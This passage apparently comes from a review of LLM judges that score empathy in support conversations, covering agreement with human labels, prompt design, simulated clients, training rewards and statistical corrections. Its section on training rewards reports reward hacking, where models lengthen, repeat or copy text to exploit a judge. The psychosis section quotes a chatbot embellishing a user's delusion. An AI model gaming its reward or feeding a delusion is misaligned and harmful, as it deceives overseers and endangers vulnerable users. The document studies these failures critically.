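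Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 237 conversations on the three EPITOME components, using a prompt adapted from Kumar and colleagues. Its scores were significantly lower for the non-empathetic version on all three, but did not differ significantly between the other two versions. Users' own reports differed little across the three versions.

| Average | Non-empathetic | Standard | Empathetic |
|---|---|---|---|
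| Users' weekly rating of the chatbot as empathetic | 4.62 | 4.79 | 4.96 |
| Usefulness of its advice (1 to 5) | 4.06 | 3.96 | 3.87 |
| Intention to follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.36 | 4.33 | 4.23 |
| Self-reported daily steps | 4,741 | 5,217 | 4,885 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The empathy ratings are in the intended order, but each has a margin of error of about 0.8, so the trial may have been too small to show that users noticed. The interviews are better evidence that many did not notice. One participant "did not really care about it being empathetic", because the chatbot's job was to get people moving.

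Li and colleagues argue that empathy can help people who don't consciously notice it. Participants' intention to follow advice and their confidence that they could do so both improved faster with the empathetic version, but by only 0.011 points a day on a five-point scale. Daily steps rose over the trial with every version, and some participants credited the regular check-ins. Of the 18 people who dropped out, nine had last used the non-empathetic version, six the standard and three the empathetic. A split this uneven would happen by chance more than one time in five.

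The team also correlated Gemini's scores with users' reports after each conversation. Scores for emotional reactions correlated with usefulness (0.249), intention (0.156) and confidence (0.139), and scores for interpretations correlated with usefulness (0.143). Three components and three reports make nine tests, and only the 0.249 correlation would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. The calculation also seems to treat all 237 conversations as independent, although each participant supplied many of them.

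Even the correlation of 0.249 between warmth and usefulness doesn't show that warmth made the advice more useful. The least warm version had the highest average usefulness, so the correlation probably comes from differences between people or between conversations with the same version. For example, someone who reports a successful week may get a warmer reply and also feel better about the advice.

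### Predicting what other people prefer

LLM scores predict outsiders' preferences better than these users' reports. In the practice study by Kumar and colleagues, GPT-4o played a person in trouble, coached some of the participants and scored their messages. Then 150 independent raters with no training each compared ten pairs of conversations and answered "Which conversation would make someone sharing a trouble feel more heard?"

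Observers preferred the higher-scored conversation more often as the gap in scores grew, choosing it 73% of the time when the gap was five points and 93% when it was ten. A curve fitted to all 1,500 choices rises less steeply, to 65% at five points and 79% at ten. Coaching raised scores by about 2.9 points. Kumar and colleagues say that an observer would prefer the coached version about two-thirds of the time, but their fitted curve implies about 58%.

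The correlation of 0.85 given earlier was with a ranking built from the LLM's choices between pairs of conversations. The correlation with the LLM's rubric scores was lower, at 0.75. A team that only needs to rank conversations may therefore do better by asking for comparisons, although the LLM's ranking took 50,000 comparisons.

These results support using LLM scores to predict what an untrained reader will consider good support. They can't show how a recipient would feel, because the recipient was GPT-4o and the raters had to imagine a person in its place. The supporters were the only people in the conversations, and their reports can't show this either. They said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much" after 87% of conversations, while the LLM judge rated only 9% that highly.

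### Skill, experience or outcome

In Xu and Jiang's customer-service data, the outsiders who rated perceived empathy also estimated how satisfied they would have been as the customer. Estimated satisfaction correlated more strongly with helpfulness (0.580) than with engagement (0.410) or understanding (0.396), and only weakly with sympathy (0.099). Because the same raters gave both ratings, a good general impression could have raised both. These figures don't establish that real customers were more satisfied when they felt understood.

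In SENSE-7, users' empathy ratings correlated at 0.60 to 0.66 with the same users' reports of success, engagement, a positive interaction and willingness to use the chatbot again. In the coaching trial, where Gemini rated the empathy and users rated the advice, no reported correlation was above 0.25. The studies differ in many other ways, but a strong correlation between two answers from one person is weak evidence that a judge's score will predict either answer.

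Expert labels are the most suitable reference for training counsellors, because the aim is to teach a defined skill. Trainees can't tell from a recipient's gratitude whether they gave advice too early. An LLM judge that agrees with experts can be useful in training even if it predicts recipients' feelings badly.

A company that wants its users to feel understood has to ask them whether they do, ideally soon after the conversation and with a question about what they had hoped for. Some people rate everything highly, so having the same person rate several versions is better than comparing averages from different people. Crowdworkers are a cheaper substitute, but a kappa of 0.33 is too low to treat their ratings as the recipients' own.

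If the purpose is to change behaviour or improve health, judges' scores should be compared with that outcome, measured in a trial large enough to detect a plausible effect. Li and colleagues cite an average gain of 735 steps a day across 19 trials of older coaching chatbots. In their own trial, the average for each version had a margin of error of roughly 700 steps, so even a difference of 735 steps between versions would have been hard to detect.

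## Why prompted judges miss some labels

Xu and Jiang found in 2024 that GPT-4 agreed poorly with EPITOME's crowd labels, with a macro-F1 of about 45, compared with 77 for the best fine-tuned classifier. Kumar and colleagues later found that Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to expert agreement on replies from the same corpus. The two studies used different models, prompts, reference labels and metrics, any of which could explain the different results.

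Xu and Jiang published precision and recall for each EMH label for every model except GPT-4. Those figures are enough to calculate weighted kappa, the metric Kumar and colleagues used, which makes the two sets of results easier to compare.

| Component | Flan-T5-XL, fine-tuned, and crowd | Flan-T5-XXL, prompted, and crowd | Gemini and crowd | Gemini and experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
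| Interpretations | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Explorations | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.76 |

The two Flan columns come from about 600 test replies and the two Gemini columns from only 50, so small differences mean little. GPT-4 is not included, but its macro-F1 on EMH was only 2.5 points higher than the prompted Flan-T5-XXL's.

When scored against the crowd labels, Gemini did clearly better than Flan-T5-XXL, a 2022 model, only on emotional reactions. It did well on the other two components only against the expert labels.

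### Stronger models

Newer models are better at this kind of task, as the five that outdid GPT-4o-mini on psychotherapy transcripts showed.

*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (Zhang and Zhong, 2025) tested the effect of model size more directly. The study prompted Qwen3 and Llama models to name the emotion in Reddit texts, choosing from seven categories. It also trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity without changing the model. For the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, prompting was 51% accurate and the probe 72%. For the 8-billion-parameter version, prompting was 79% accurate and the probe 81%. The small model's internal activity therefore contained information about emotion that its answers didn't reflect, whereas the larger model's answers reflected nearly all the information its probe detected.

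The reference labels in that experiment came from a larger Qwen3 model given the same prompt. This is useful here because the probe had no human annotators' habits to learn, though it would be a serious flaw in a test of accuracy. Without those habits to learn, the advantage of training almost vanished at a modest model size. Naming an emotion is easier than grading a reply, but the result suggests that when a strong model trails a classifier by a wide margin, the cause is often something other than the model's ability.

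### Annotators' conventions

The crowdworkers probably applied fairly consistent rules that the experts and Gemini didn't share. The fine-tuned classifier predicted the crowd labels with kappas of 0.79 and 0.82, but those labels agreed with the experts' at only 0.37 for interpretations and 0.51 for explorations. If the crowdworkers had differed from the experts only through carelessness, their errors would have been random, and no classifier could have predicted their labels that well.

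Those rules are harder to identify. Xu and Jiang's prompt for GPT-4 already included one obvious candidate, which is to give a strong interpretation score to a supporter who describes a similar experience. Šuppa and Kopčan's experiments with rewritten questions suggest that other rules may be difficult to put into words.

The experts' guide and scored examples in Gemini's prompt also moved its ratings away from the crowd's. The table therefore can't show whether Gemini naturally rates more like experts or did so because it followed their instructions.

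### Rare labels

A prompt usually doesn't include how common each label is, whereas a classifier learns this from its training data. The prompted Flan-T5-XXL labeled about 187 interpretations as weak in a test set that contained 19 weak ones, and only nine of those labels were correct.

GPT-4 made a similar error on ESConv, the corpus where each strategy became a yes/no question. The label counts and GPT-4's accuracy and macro-recall give a rough estimate of how often it answered "yes".

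| | Answers that were "yes" | True "yes" labels found | "Yes" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 12% | | |
| Flan-T5-Large, fine-tuned | 10% | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 21% | 64% | 36% |
| GPT-4, few-shot | 32% | 74% | 27% |

These estimates treat the seven strategies as one label of average frequency. For Flan-T5-XXL, whose full results are public, the same method comes within a percentage point of the true recall for both answers.

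Worked examples hurt GPT-4's performance (few-shot row). The prompt contained one example of each answer, which may have led the model to treat "yes" and "no" as equally common.

Correcting how often GPT-4 answers "yes" would help less than the table suggests. If its confidence is normally distributed with the same spread for both kinds of item, answering "yes" 12% of the time would raise its estimated macro-F1 from 0.61 to 0.68 with examples, but only from 0.68 to 0.70 without them. The classifier's estimate is 0.77. Misjudged frequency therefore explains most of the harm from the examples, but only about a fifth of the gap between zero-shot GPT-4 and the classifier. The classifier matched GPT-4's macro-recall while answering "yes" half as often, so it was better at telling the strategies apart.

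Other prompted models also overuse rare labels. In *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues (2026) had four models label emotions in DailyDialog, a set of everyday conversations in which 83% of utterances are neutral. The best F1 for "neutral" was 0.83, while always answering "neutral" would score about 0.91.

### Definitions that differ between corpora

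*A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing* (2022) sorted research papers by how they describe empathy. Some gave no definition, some treated empathy and sympathy as the same thing, and others gave a full account based on psychological theory.

Three years later, Lahnala and the same three colleagues measured the practical effect. For all 306 ordered pairs of 18 tasks, they trained a RoBERTa model on the first task and then the second, and compared it with a model trained on the second task alone. If the tasks measured one underlying quality, training on one should often improve performance on another. Significant improvements were rare, and significant harm was much more common. Earlier training never significantly improved performance on any of the abstract tasks, which include all three EPITOME components.

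Two of the researchers had also rated how detailed each task's definition was and how directly its labels followed from that definition. Differences in these ratings predicted the change in performance better than dataset size or text similarity did. The exact ranking of the predictors is tentative because the pairs overlap and the ratings are subjective, but a classifier trained on one empathy dataset is clearly a poor substitute for one trained on another.

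Differences between corpora can't explain the conflicting EPITOME results, because both studies used EPITOME's definitions. Vagueness in those definitions might explain part of the conflict. On interpretations, two of the three pairs of experts had kappas of only 0.26 and 0.29, while the third pair had 0.62. One expert evidently set the boundaries between labels differently from the other two. A model prompted with such a vague definition has to set its own boundaries.

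### Implicit meaning and context

Xu and Jiang suggest that language models struggle to judge empathy because people often convey it implicitly and because its meaning depends on the speakers' roles. In one EPITOME exchange, a person writes that they felt nothing when their grandfather died. The responder begins with "Same", describes their own numbness after a similar death, and says the grief "caught up with me eventually". This story may reassure the poster that their reaction is normal, even though the responder never writes "I understand".

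Missing context is a weak explanation for the EMH results, because each item is one post and one reply, and GPT-4 saw both. Sharma and colleagues' classifier also did almost as well on interpretations without the post as with it, so most of the crowd labels must depend on the wording of the reply.

Implicit meaning seems to make the task harder for people as well as models. Across the 21 questions in Kumar and colleagues' study, Gemini tended to agree more with the experts where the experts agreed more with one another (a correlation of 0.67). The corresponding correlation for crowdworkers was 0.17. Ben Khalifa and colleagues examined lines from a television comedy on which only two or three of five annotators agreed. The speaker's intention was unclear in most of these lines, and explicit emotion words were usually absent.

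### Disagreement among people

If raters disagree at random, even a perfect judge will fail to match some of their labels. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) reports rater agreement for UPHELD, a collection of dialogues by professional scriptwriters on tasks such as tutoring and customer service. Language models wrote alternative next turns, and five people rated how similar each one was to the scriptwriter's turn in content and style, and whether it was reasonable. Cohen's kappa between pairs of raters averaged 0.33.

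The researchers then grouped the items by how many raters chose the most common score and measured how often individual raters and LLM judges matched that score.

| Raters who agreed | Human raters | Judge using a 1–5 scale | Judge answering yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| 3 or 4 of 5 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| All 5 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.93 |

Both judges did better where people agreed, but the judge using the scale still missed the winning score on 37% of the unanimous items, so disagreement among people isn't the only limit. The unanimous items were probably also easier, since people agreed most on obvious cases, such as turns picked at random and paraphrases of the scriptwriter's own line. The yes/no column is higher partly because fewer wrong answers are possible.

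UPHELD doesn't measure empathy. The comparison may also be unfair to the LLM judges. The human raters scored similarity to a reference turn, but Subasic and colleagues describe the judges as "reference-free", and a judge that can't see the reference turn can't score similarity to it.

Random disagreement in the EMH labels does not explain GPT-4's low scores well. A classifier reached kappas of 0.75 to 0.82 with the same labels, so any limit that noise sets on kappa must be at least that high.

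### Near misses

Macro-F1 gives no credit for near misses. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Llama 3.3 and human experts judged whether chatbots maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced a claim after a user challenged it. Llama's kappa with an expert was 0.52, compared with 0.54 between two experts. Both kappas rose to 0.67 after the team merged "maintained" with "modified" and "abandoned" with "replaced".

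Although the kappas were nearly equal, Llama gave the same label as the two experts only 45% of the time when they had agreed on one of the four labels. Its errors therefore weren't confined to cases that the experts also found difficult. Most were about the degree of revision, since Llama matched the experts 85% of the time with the merged labels.

On EMH, near misses explain only a little of the prompted Flan-T5-XXL's low agreement. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, raises its score on emotional reactions from 0.28 to 0.46, but adds less than 0.1 on the other two components. About two-fifths of its errors on interpretations were off by two levels. It remains far below the fine-tuned classifier on every component.

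### What changes to the prompt achieve

Detailed instructions have produced some of the largest gains, including the average rise of 24% in the study of working alliance. But instructions written for people may not be the best ones for a model. Subasic and colleagues found that their judges did worse with the human raters' instructions than with prompts written separately for the judges.

GPT-4's results on ESConv show that more examples don't reliably help. A set of examples that matches the real label frequencies might work better than one example of each label, but Xu and Jiang didn't test this.

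The effect of asking for reasoning depends on the question. The table gives the average weighted kappa with the experts for each of the four schemes Kumar and colleagues used, first for the prompt with scored examples and then for the chain-of-thought prompt.

| Scheme | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmpatheticDialogues | 0.45, 0.50 | 0.25, 0.28 | 0.32, 0.44 |
| EPITOME | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60, 0.53 | 0.67, 0.65 |
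| Perceived Empathy | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.44, 0.54 | 0.54, 0.61 |
| Lend an Ear | 0.51, 0.46 | 0.46, 0.26 | 0.47, 0.38 |

All three models did worse with chain-of-thought on Lend an Ear and better on EmpatheticDialogues. Lend an Ear covers particular behaviours in long conversations, and long reasoning may lead a model to report behaviours that aren't there or miss ones that are. Reasoning may help more when the label is a broad impression. With 50 conversations per scheme, this is only a hypothesis.

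In UPHELD, asking for an explanation lowered the yes/no judge's correlation with human scores for content from 0.40 to 0.23, and for style from 0.35 to 0.15. The explanation made little difference to the judge that used a 1–5 scale.

Yes/no questions did better than the scale on UPHELD, with correlations of 0.40 versus 0.26 for content and 0.35 versus 0.24 for style. But the scale did better on content in a second dataset, built from public chatbot comparisons (0.41 versus 0.32). These comparisons are approximate because the paper uses different correlation coefficients for the two kinds of answer. With a yes/no question, the judge doesn't have to place a reply on a scale, but the answer loses the distinction between weak and strong empathy that EPITOME is meant to record.

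Calibration adjusts a judge's scores to match some human labels. In Šuppa and Kopčan's tests, it closed 23% of the gap to the better method, while rewriting the questions closed 72%. A monotonic adjustment moves the cutoffs without changing which replies the judge ranks highest, so it mainly helps when the judge assigns a label too often or too rarely.

Subasic and colleagues also trained statistical models to predict human scores from the LLM judges' scores and several measures of text similarity. The best, a random forest, reached a correlation of 0.63 for content on UPHELD, compared with 0.40 for the best single judge. Much of that gain came from the similarity measures, one of which reached 0.58 alone. But a flexible correction can learn one dataset's peculiarities, as a classifier does. On two other datasets, the random forest's correlations fell to 0.23 and 0.32, while two simpler models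 kept correlations of about 0.5 or higher.

### Asking whether a label is plausible

Ben Khalifa and colleagues question the assumption that every utterance has one correct label. They had four people relabel 200 utterances from each of four emotion datasets and counted the original label as a fifth annotation. Average kappas ranged from 0.14 to 0.43, and at least four of the five labels matched for only 35% of utterances.

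In the first analysis, a model's answer counted as correct if it matched any of the five annotators' labels. Accuracy across eight models ranged from 70% to 97%, but this standard is easy to meet. A model that matched each annotator only 35% of the time would match at least one of the five 88% of the time, if the matches were independent.

In the second method, the judge sees the utterance, the conversation and one emotion, and decides whether that emotion is plausible. It repeats this for every emotion, so it can accept several or none. Llama-70B's agreement with the human annotations, measured by kappa, was 0.67 on DailyDialog and 0.49 to 0.55 on the other three datasets. Across all six judges, kappas ranged from 0.32 to 0.67.

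These results are promising, but the false-positive rates don't establish the paper's conclusion that judges are cautious about accepting labels. In every row of the results, the false-positive rate is exactly one minus the accuracy, so it adds no information. The reference labels are also incomplete because each annotator chose a single emotion. An emotion that all five considered possible but none chose counts as implausible.

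GPT-4's extra "yes" answers on ESConv raise the same problem, because each utterance in that dataset has only one strategy label. To test plausibility judging fairly, annotators therefore need to mark every label they would accept. Plausibility judging could suit empathy well, since a reply can reasonably count as both a weak and a strong interpretation.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

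The most useful next experiment would run current prompted models and a fine-tuned classifier on the same replies and score both against crowd and expert labels. The explanations for the missed labels predict different results for this experiment. Including GPT-4-0613, if it is still available, would show how much the models themselves have improved.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Older models were weaker | With the same prompt, current models approach the classifier on crowd labels and GPT-4 does not |
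| Annotators had their own conventions | The classifier does better on crowd labels and the prompted models on expert labels |
| Models misjudge label frequency | Prompted models rank replies well, and moving their cutoffs closes most of the gap |
| The definition is vague | Clearer wording raises agreement among experts as well as between experts and models |
| People disagree | Both methods fail mainly on replies that divide the raters |
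| The metric penalises near misses | The gap nearly disappears with weighted kappa |
| Empathy is implicit | Prompted models fail on replies that convey understanding without stating it, even where experts agree |

Several crowdworkers and several experts would need to label each reply, because one label isn't enough to tell a convention from a mistake. The prompted models should be run with and without the experts' guide. About 300 replies would give a margin of error of roughly 0.07 around a correlation of 0.6. The sample should include extra replies with rare labels.

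A smaller version would take little work, because the EMH labels and the annotations by Kumar and colleagues are both public. A researcher could train a classifier on EMH, leaving out the 50 replies that the experts scored, and then test it on those 50. If conventions are the main cause, the classifier's kappa on explorations should be near 0.8 with the crowd labels but closer to 0.5 with the experts. Gemini's kappa with the experts was 0.76.

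## Judges in evaluation pipelines: failures and corrections

Developers usually combine a judge's scores for individual replies into a benchmark average, use them to decide which chatbot to release, or train a new model to score higher. Errors can enter before the judge reads anything, for example when a simulated user behaves unlike a real one, or later, when a team applies a judge to chatbots or conversations that nobody has checked it on.

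### Simulated clients

*When Clients Stop Following* (Qin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 AI counsellors on simulated clients. It argues that the clients in existing benchmarks give in too easily. A client who starts out resistant agrees with the counsellor after a few turns, so any fluent counsellor looks effective. The team therefore built CARS, a simulator that gives each client negative beliefs. If the counsellor says something that confirms one of them, the client becomes defensive or avoids the subject.

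DeepSeek-V3.2 both played the clients and scored the sessions, and it gave general-purpose models very high scores. On a scale of therapy skills, GPT-5.4 scored 9.33 with resistant clients, while the best existing counselling model scored 5.83. All four general-purpose models scored 0.42 to 1.20 points higher with resistant clients than with cooperative ones. Qin and colleagues think these models avoided the resistance by explaining psychology and asking for information instead of addressing the client's objections, and that the judge gave high scores to the smooth conversation that followed.

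The evidence for this explanation is mixed. The paper reports clients cooperating with the general-purpose models in more than 70% of turns, but its results show explicit resistance in 43% of client turns with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 52% with MiniMax-M2.5. With STREAMS, the team's own counsellor, the figure was 19% to 28%, depending on the version.

Four licensed therapists also rated sessions from six counsellors and gave the highest marks to STREAMS-RG, a version of STREAMS that uses GPT-5.4 to write its replies. Qin and colleagues say these ratings directly contradict the judge's ranking. However, the therapists rated none of the four general-purpose counsellors. Among the six they rated, the judge also put STREAMS-RG first on four of its five counsellor scales. The study describes a plausible way for a judge to reward avoidance, but it doesn't show that therapists would mark GPT-5.4 down.

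*ESC-Judge* (Madani and Srihari, 2025) automates the whole comparison between two chatbots. It generates a help-seeker with a personality, a life history and a source of stress. Each chatbot holds a session with that help-seeker, and an LLM judge picks the better chatbot based on skills from an established model of counselling. The judge's choices matched those of PhD-level annotators 85% of the time for exploration, 83% for insight and 86% for action.

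These figures measure only the judging. If the help-seekers are unrealistically cooperative, the conversations will be unrealistic even if the judge and the annotators agree perfectly. The judge's remaining errors also make chatbots look more alike than they are. If a judge reverses 15% of choices at random, a chatbot that should win 60% of comparisons will win 57%.

### Narrow questions about safety

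The psychosis study by Reese and colleagues used seven yes/no questions, including whether a reply validated a delusion or failed to suggest professional help. Three clinical psychologists and two psychiatrists advised on the questions. Two people then rated all 64 replies, with a kappa of 0.80, and settled their disagreements by discussion.

Kappa with the agreed labels was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Qwen, 0.56 for Kimi and 0.74 for a majority vote of the three. Agreement varied much more between questions than between judges. The panel's kappa was 0.97 on whether the reply failed to recommend professional help, but only 0.34 on whether it encouraged or embellished the delusion.

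When one user claimed to have magical powers and described enemies who moved through the light, Llama embellished the story by suggesting "a protective barrier", which could be physical or metaphysical "depending on the nature of your powers". A team that looked only at the panel's overall kappa might trust the panel to catch such replies. It would be safer to use the panel to check for referrals and have people check for embellishment.

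Clinicians helped write the questions, but the two raters had no clinical training. The kappas therefore measure how closely the judges matched trained laypeople, and clinicians might have answered differently. All 16 test messages came from descriptions of people with psychosis. The rubric penalises any advice other than a referral, which would make little sense for most users. Before applying the rubric, a company would need a reliable way to identify the conversations it suits.

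### Emotional conversations with ChatGPT

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, applied LLM judges to real conversations on a much larger scale. The team, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, wrote 25 prompts, each to detect one sign of emotional use. The prompts produced about 36 million labels for more than 3 million conversations. To protect privacy, nobody read the conversations.

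Five of the prompts ask broad questions, such as whether a conversation suggests loneliness. The other 20 look for specific behaviour, such as the chatbot calling the user by a pet name, and run only if a related broad question got a "yes". This saves a lot of computation, but the specific prompts can't recover cases that the broad ones miss. If each stage finds 80% of true cases and their errors are independent, the two together find only 64%.

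In the standard version, the judge uses a specific prompt to label each message separately, and one positive message makes the whole conversation positive. Long conversations therefore have more chances of a false alarm. With a false-positive rate of 1% per message and independent errors, the judge would wrongly flag about 5% of conversations with five messages and 39% of those with 50. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this bias and include an analysis that adjusts for it. For the ChatGPT platform data, they instead judged each conversation in a single query. This removes the repeated chances of error, but the accuracy of the single-query version can't be inferred from a check of the message-by-message version.

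The main finding is that a small number of users account for a disproportionate share of emotional conversations. Occasional false positives probably don't explain this. Most heavy users triggered most of the classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations, which would be impossible if the judge wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary conversations. Among roughly 400 users who answered a survey, those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often.

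This evidence supports comparisons between groups more than it supports exact rates. Phang and colleagues call the labels descriptive statistics and expect some conversations to be mislabeled. A company would need much stronger evidence to act on one user's label, for example by showing that user a warning about emotional dependence.

### Empathy scores as training rewards

A judge's errors in a benchmark don't change the chatbot, but when the judge's score is used as a training reward, the chatbot learns to do whatever raises that score, including things the judge scores highly by mistake.

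*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on conversations with simulated users. DeepSeek-V3 played each user, who had a personality, a problem and a hidden intention. After every reply from Qwen, DeepSeek-V3 reasoned about how the user would feel and updated an emotion score from 0 to 100. The final score, divided by 100, was the reward.

The best version's score on an emotional-support benchmark rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 82.4, while its mathematics and coding scores changed little. Praise and deeper empathy became more common in its replies, and advice stayed rare. On a scale from −5 (focused on solutions) to +5 (focused on empathy), the model moved from the solution side to +4.08. Versions that didn't reason before replying tended to give generic reassurance such as "You're not alone".

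The reward may not be the only cause of the change, because the training prompt instructed the model to make a friend feel better. Whether the change is an improvement depends on the user, and the users in SENSE-7 cared more about having their perspective understood than having their feelings understood.

DeepSeek-V3 also simulated the users in the benchmark, so some of the gain may come from learning DeepSeek-V3's preferences. The trained model's score fell from 79.2 to 59.6 when the simulated users were more reserved and demanding. Training raised its score on everyday conversations from 37.8 to 62.1, a much smaller gain than on emotional support.

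Wang and colleagues call their rewards "verifiable" because each score follows from written reasoning about the user. The reasoning makes a score easier to inspect, but it doesn't show that a real person would feel the same way. They rely for that on earlier research in which the simulator's scores correlated with a psychological questionnaire and with empathy ratings. A correlation found before training may weaken once a model has learned to raise the score.

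Other training runs have produced obvious reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without improving its replies. *Echo-N1* (2025) reports severe reward hacking when a conventional reward model scored empathetic dialogue with a single number. Training was more robust when the reward model compared each reply with a reference answer and gave only a pass or fail.

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes such hacking. The researchers trained models to write replies like a person's, with the small model Qwen2.5-3B as the judge. The replies became very long, repeated details unnecessarily, included pointless questions and copied recent turns word for word. When the researchers added a reward based on length, the models began exploiting the judge in other ways. All of these exploits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which the team hadn't used for training because of its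 cost. A judge that applies EPITOME mechanically could encourage the same overuse of paraphrases and questions.

A model can exploit a judge even without training. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a model that repeatedly revises its output after feedback from an evaluator can get steadily higher scores while the true quality falls.

Some researchers have tried to design better rewards. *PERM* (2026) argues that a reward based on only one side of the conversation leads to templated replies or too little support, so it uses both the supporter's and the seeker's perspectives. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a new rubric for each turn, because people's needs change during a conversation. This method improved results on three benchmarks as scored by three LLM judges, though the judges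 may share preferences. The paper also warns that such a reward could make a chatbot more persuasive, and recommends monitoring for manipulation and over-reliance.

### Correcting a measured rate

If a judge's error rates are known, a simple formula can correct the totals it produces. Suppose an LLM judge looks for replies that dismiss the user's feelings. It flags 80% of the dismissive replies (a sensitivity of 0.8) and correctly passes 90% of the others (a specificity of 0.9). If 10% of all replies are dismissive, the share it flags is

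$$0.8 \times 0.10 + 0.1 \times 0.90 = 0.17$$

The measured rate is 17%, and more than half of the flagged replies are fine. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978, works backwards from the measured rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it by solving the equation above for the true rate:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.17 + 0.9 - 1}{0.9 + 0.8 - 1} = \frac{0.07}{0.70} = 0.10$$

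Here $p$ is the measured rate, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity. The formula corrects the overall rate but doesn't show which flags are wrong.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. With a sensitivity of 0.2 and a specificity of 0.9, the denominator is 0.1, so a one-percentage-point error in the measured rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate.

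Two studies of other tasks show how the method can fail completely. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge of transaction agents flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. No formula can recover a rate from a judge that never flags anything. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the estimate of specificity for one film catalogue was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

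The human-labelled sample therefore has to be large enough, and the reported result has to include the sample's uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated a judge's sensitivity as 0.871 from 70 labelled items and its specificity as 0.968 from 94. It computed a confidence interval by repeatedly resampling whole papers and redrawing both rates. For dialogue, the equivalent would be to resample whole conversations, because turns from the same conversation tend to be alike.

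*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also proposes a way to divide labelling between positive and negative items. When 10% of replies are truly dismissive, an error in specificity changes the corrected rate nine times as much as an equal error in sensitivity, so most of the labels should go to replies that are not dismissive.

### When the validation no longer applies

A judge's error rates depend on the text it evaluates. Suppose a team measures the rates above on one chatbot, then switches to another whose replies are harder to judge. Sensitivity stays at 0.8, but specificity falls to 0.8. If 10% of the new replies are dismissive, the judge flags 26%. Correcting that figure with the old specificity gives 23%, more than twice the true rate.

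*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* uses the term "judge invariance" for the assumption behind such reuse. Researchers make a similar assumption whenever they validate an empathy judge on Reddit replies and then use it on chatbot replies. The EPITOME classifier and GPT-5-mini differ greatly on chatbot replies, which shows how risky this assumption can be.

A new version of the judge can cause the same problem. If an update raises sensitivity from 0.8 to 0.9 and lowers specificity from 0.9 to 0.8, the measured rate in the original example rises from 17% to 27% even though the replies are the same. The developer may conclude that the chatbot has become worse. Running both versions on the same labelled replies would reveal the mistake.

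Switching judge models can also change the ranking, which adding a constant to the scores cannot fix. When Yao and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude score the same medical speeches, the two sets of scores correlated at less than 0.5.

Using one model family in several roles is a further risk, even where direct self-preference seems small. In the study by Qin and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 was the client, the judge and one of the counsellors. It ranked itself only fifth of 19 on therapy skills. But if it wrongly predicts that a certain reply would calm a client, it may simulate a client who calms down and then credit the counsellor for it. A judge from another family would be a better check, as long as it doesn't make the same mistake.

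### Adding a small human sample

Prediction-powered inference corrects an average without estimating sensitivity or specificity. It starts with the judge's mean score on all $N$ replies and adds the mean gap between human and judge on $n$ replies that people have also rated:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(y_j - f(x_j)\bigr)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the judge's score and $y$ is the human score. In the data from Badawi and colleagues, the experts' empathy scores averaged 4.05, and Claude's averaged 0.64 points higher, at 4.69. Subtracting the difference gives a corrected estimate of 4.69 − 0.64 = 4.05. The method removes average inflation of any size, provided that the labelled replies are a random sample of the replies being evaluated.

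Its precision depends on how much the gap varies from reply to reply. In the same data, the gap between the experts and Claude had a standard deviation of 0.88 points, compared with 0.98 for the experts' own scores. With 100 labelled replies and a very large number of judged ones, the 95% margin of error is ±0.17, compared with ±0.19 from the 100 human scores alone. Thousands of judge scores therefore add about as much information as 24 extra human ratings. If the gap had a standard deviation of only 0.3, the margin would shrink to ±0.06, which would otherwise take more than 1,000 human ratings.

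A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when it is less informative:

$$\hat{\mu} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(\bar{f}_{\text{all}} - \bar{f}_{\text{labelled}})$$

The estimate now starts from the human average $\bar{y}$ and moves up if the judge happened to score the labelled replies lower than the whole set. With the best choice of $\lambda$ and many judged replies, $n$ human labels give about the same precision as $n/(1 - r^2)$ labels would without the judge, where $r$ is the correlation between judge and human scores on single replies. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 labels are equivalent to 133, and with a correlation of 0.9, they are equivalent to 526. The high system-level correlations in many papers can't be used as $r$, because $r$ is an item-level correlation.

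Related methods differ mainly in how they use the labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a method that converts each judge label into the expected human label, then adds the average remaining difference from the actual human labels.

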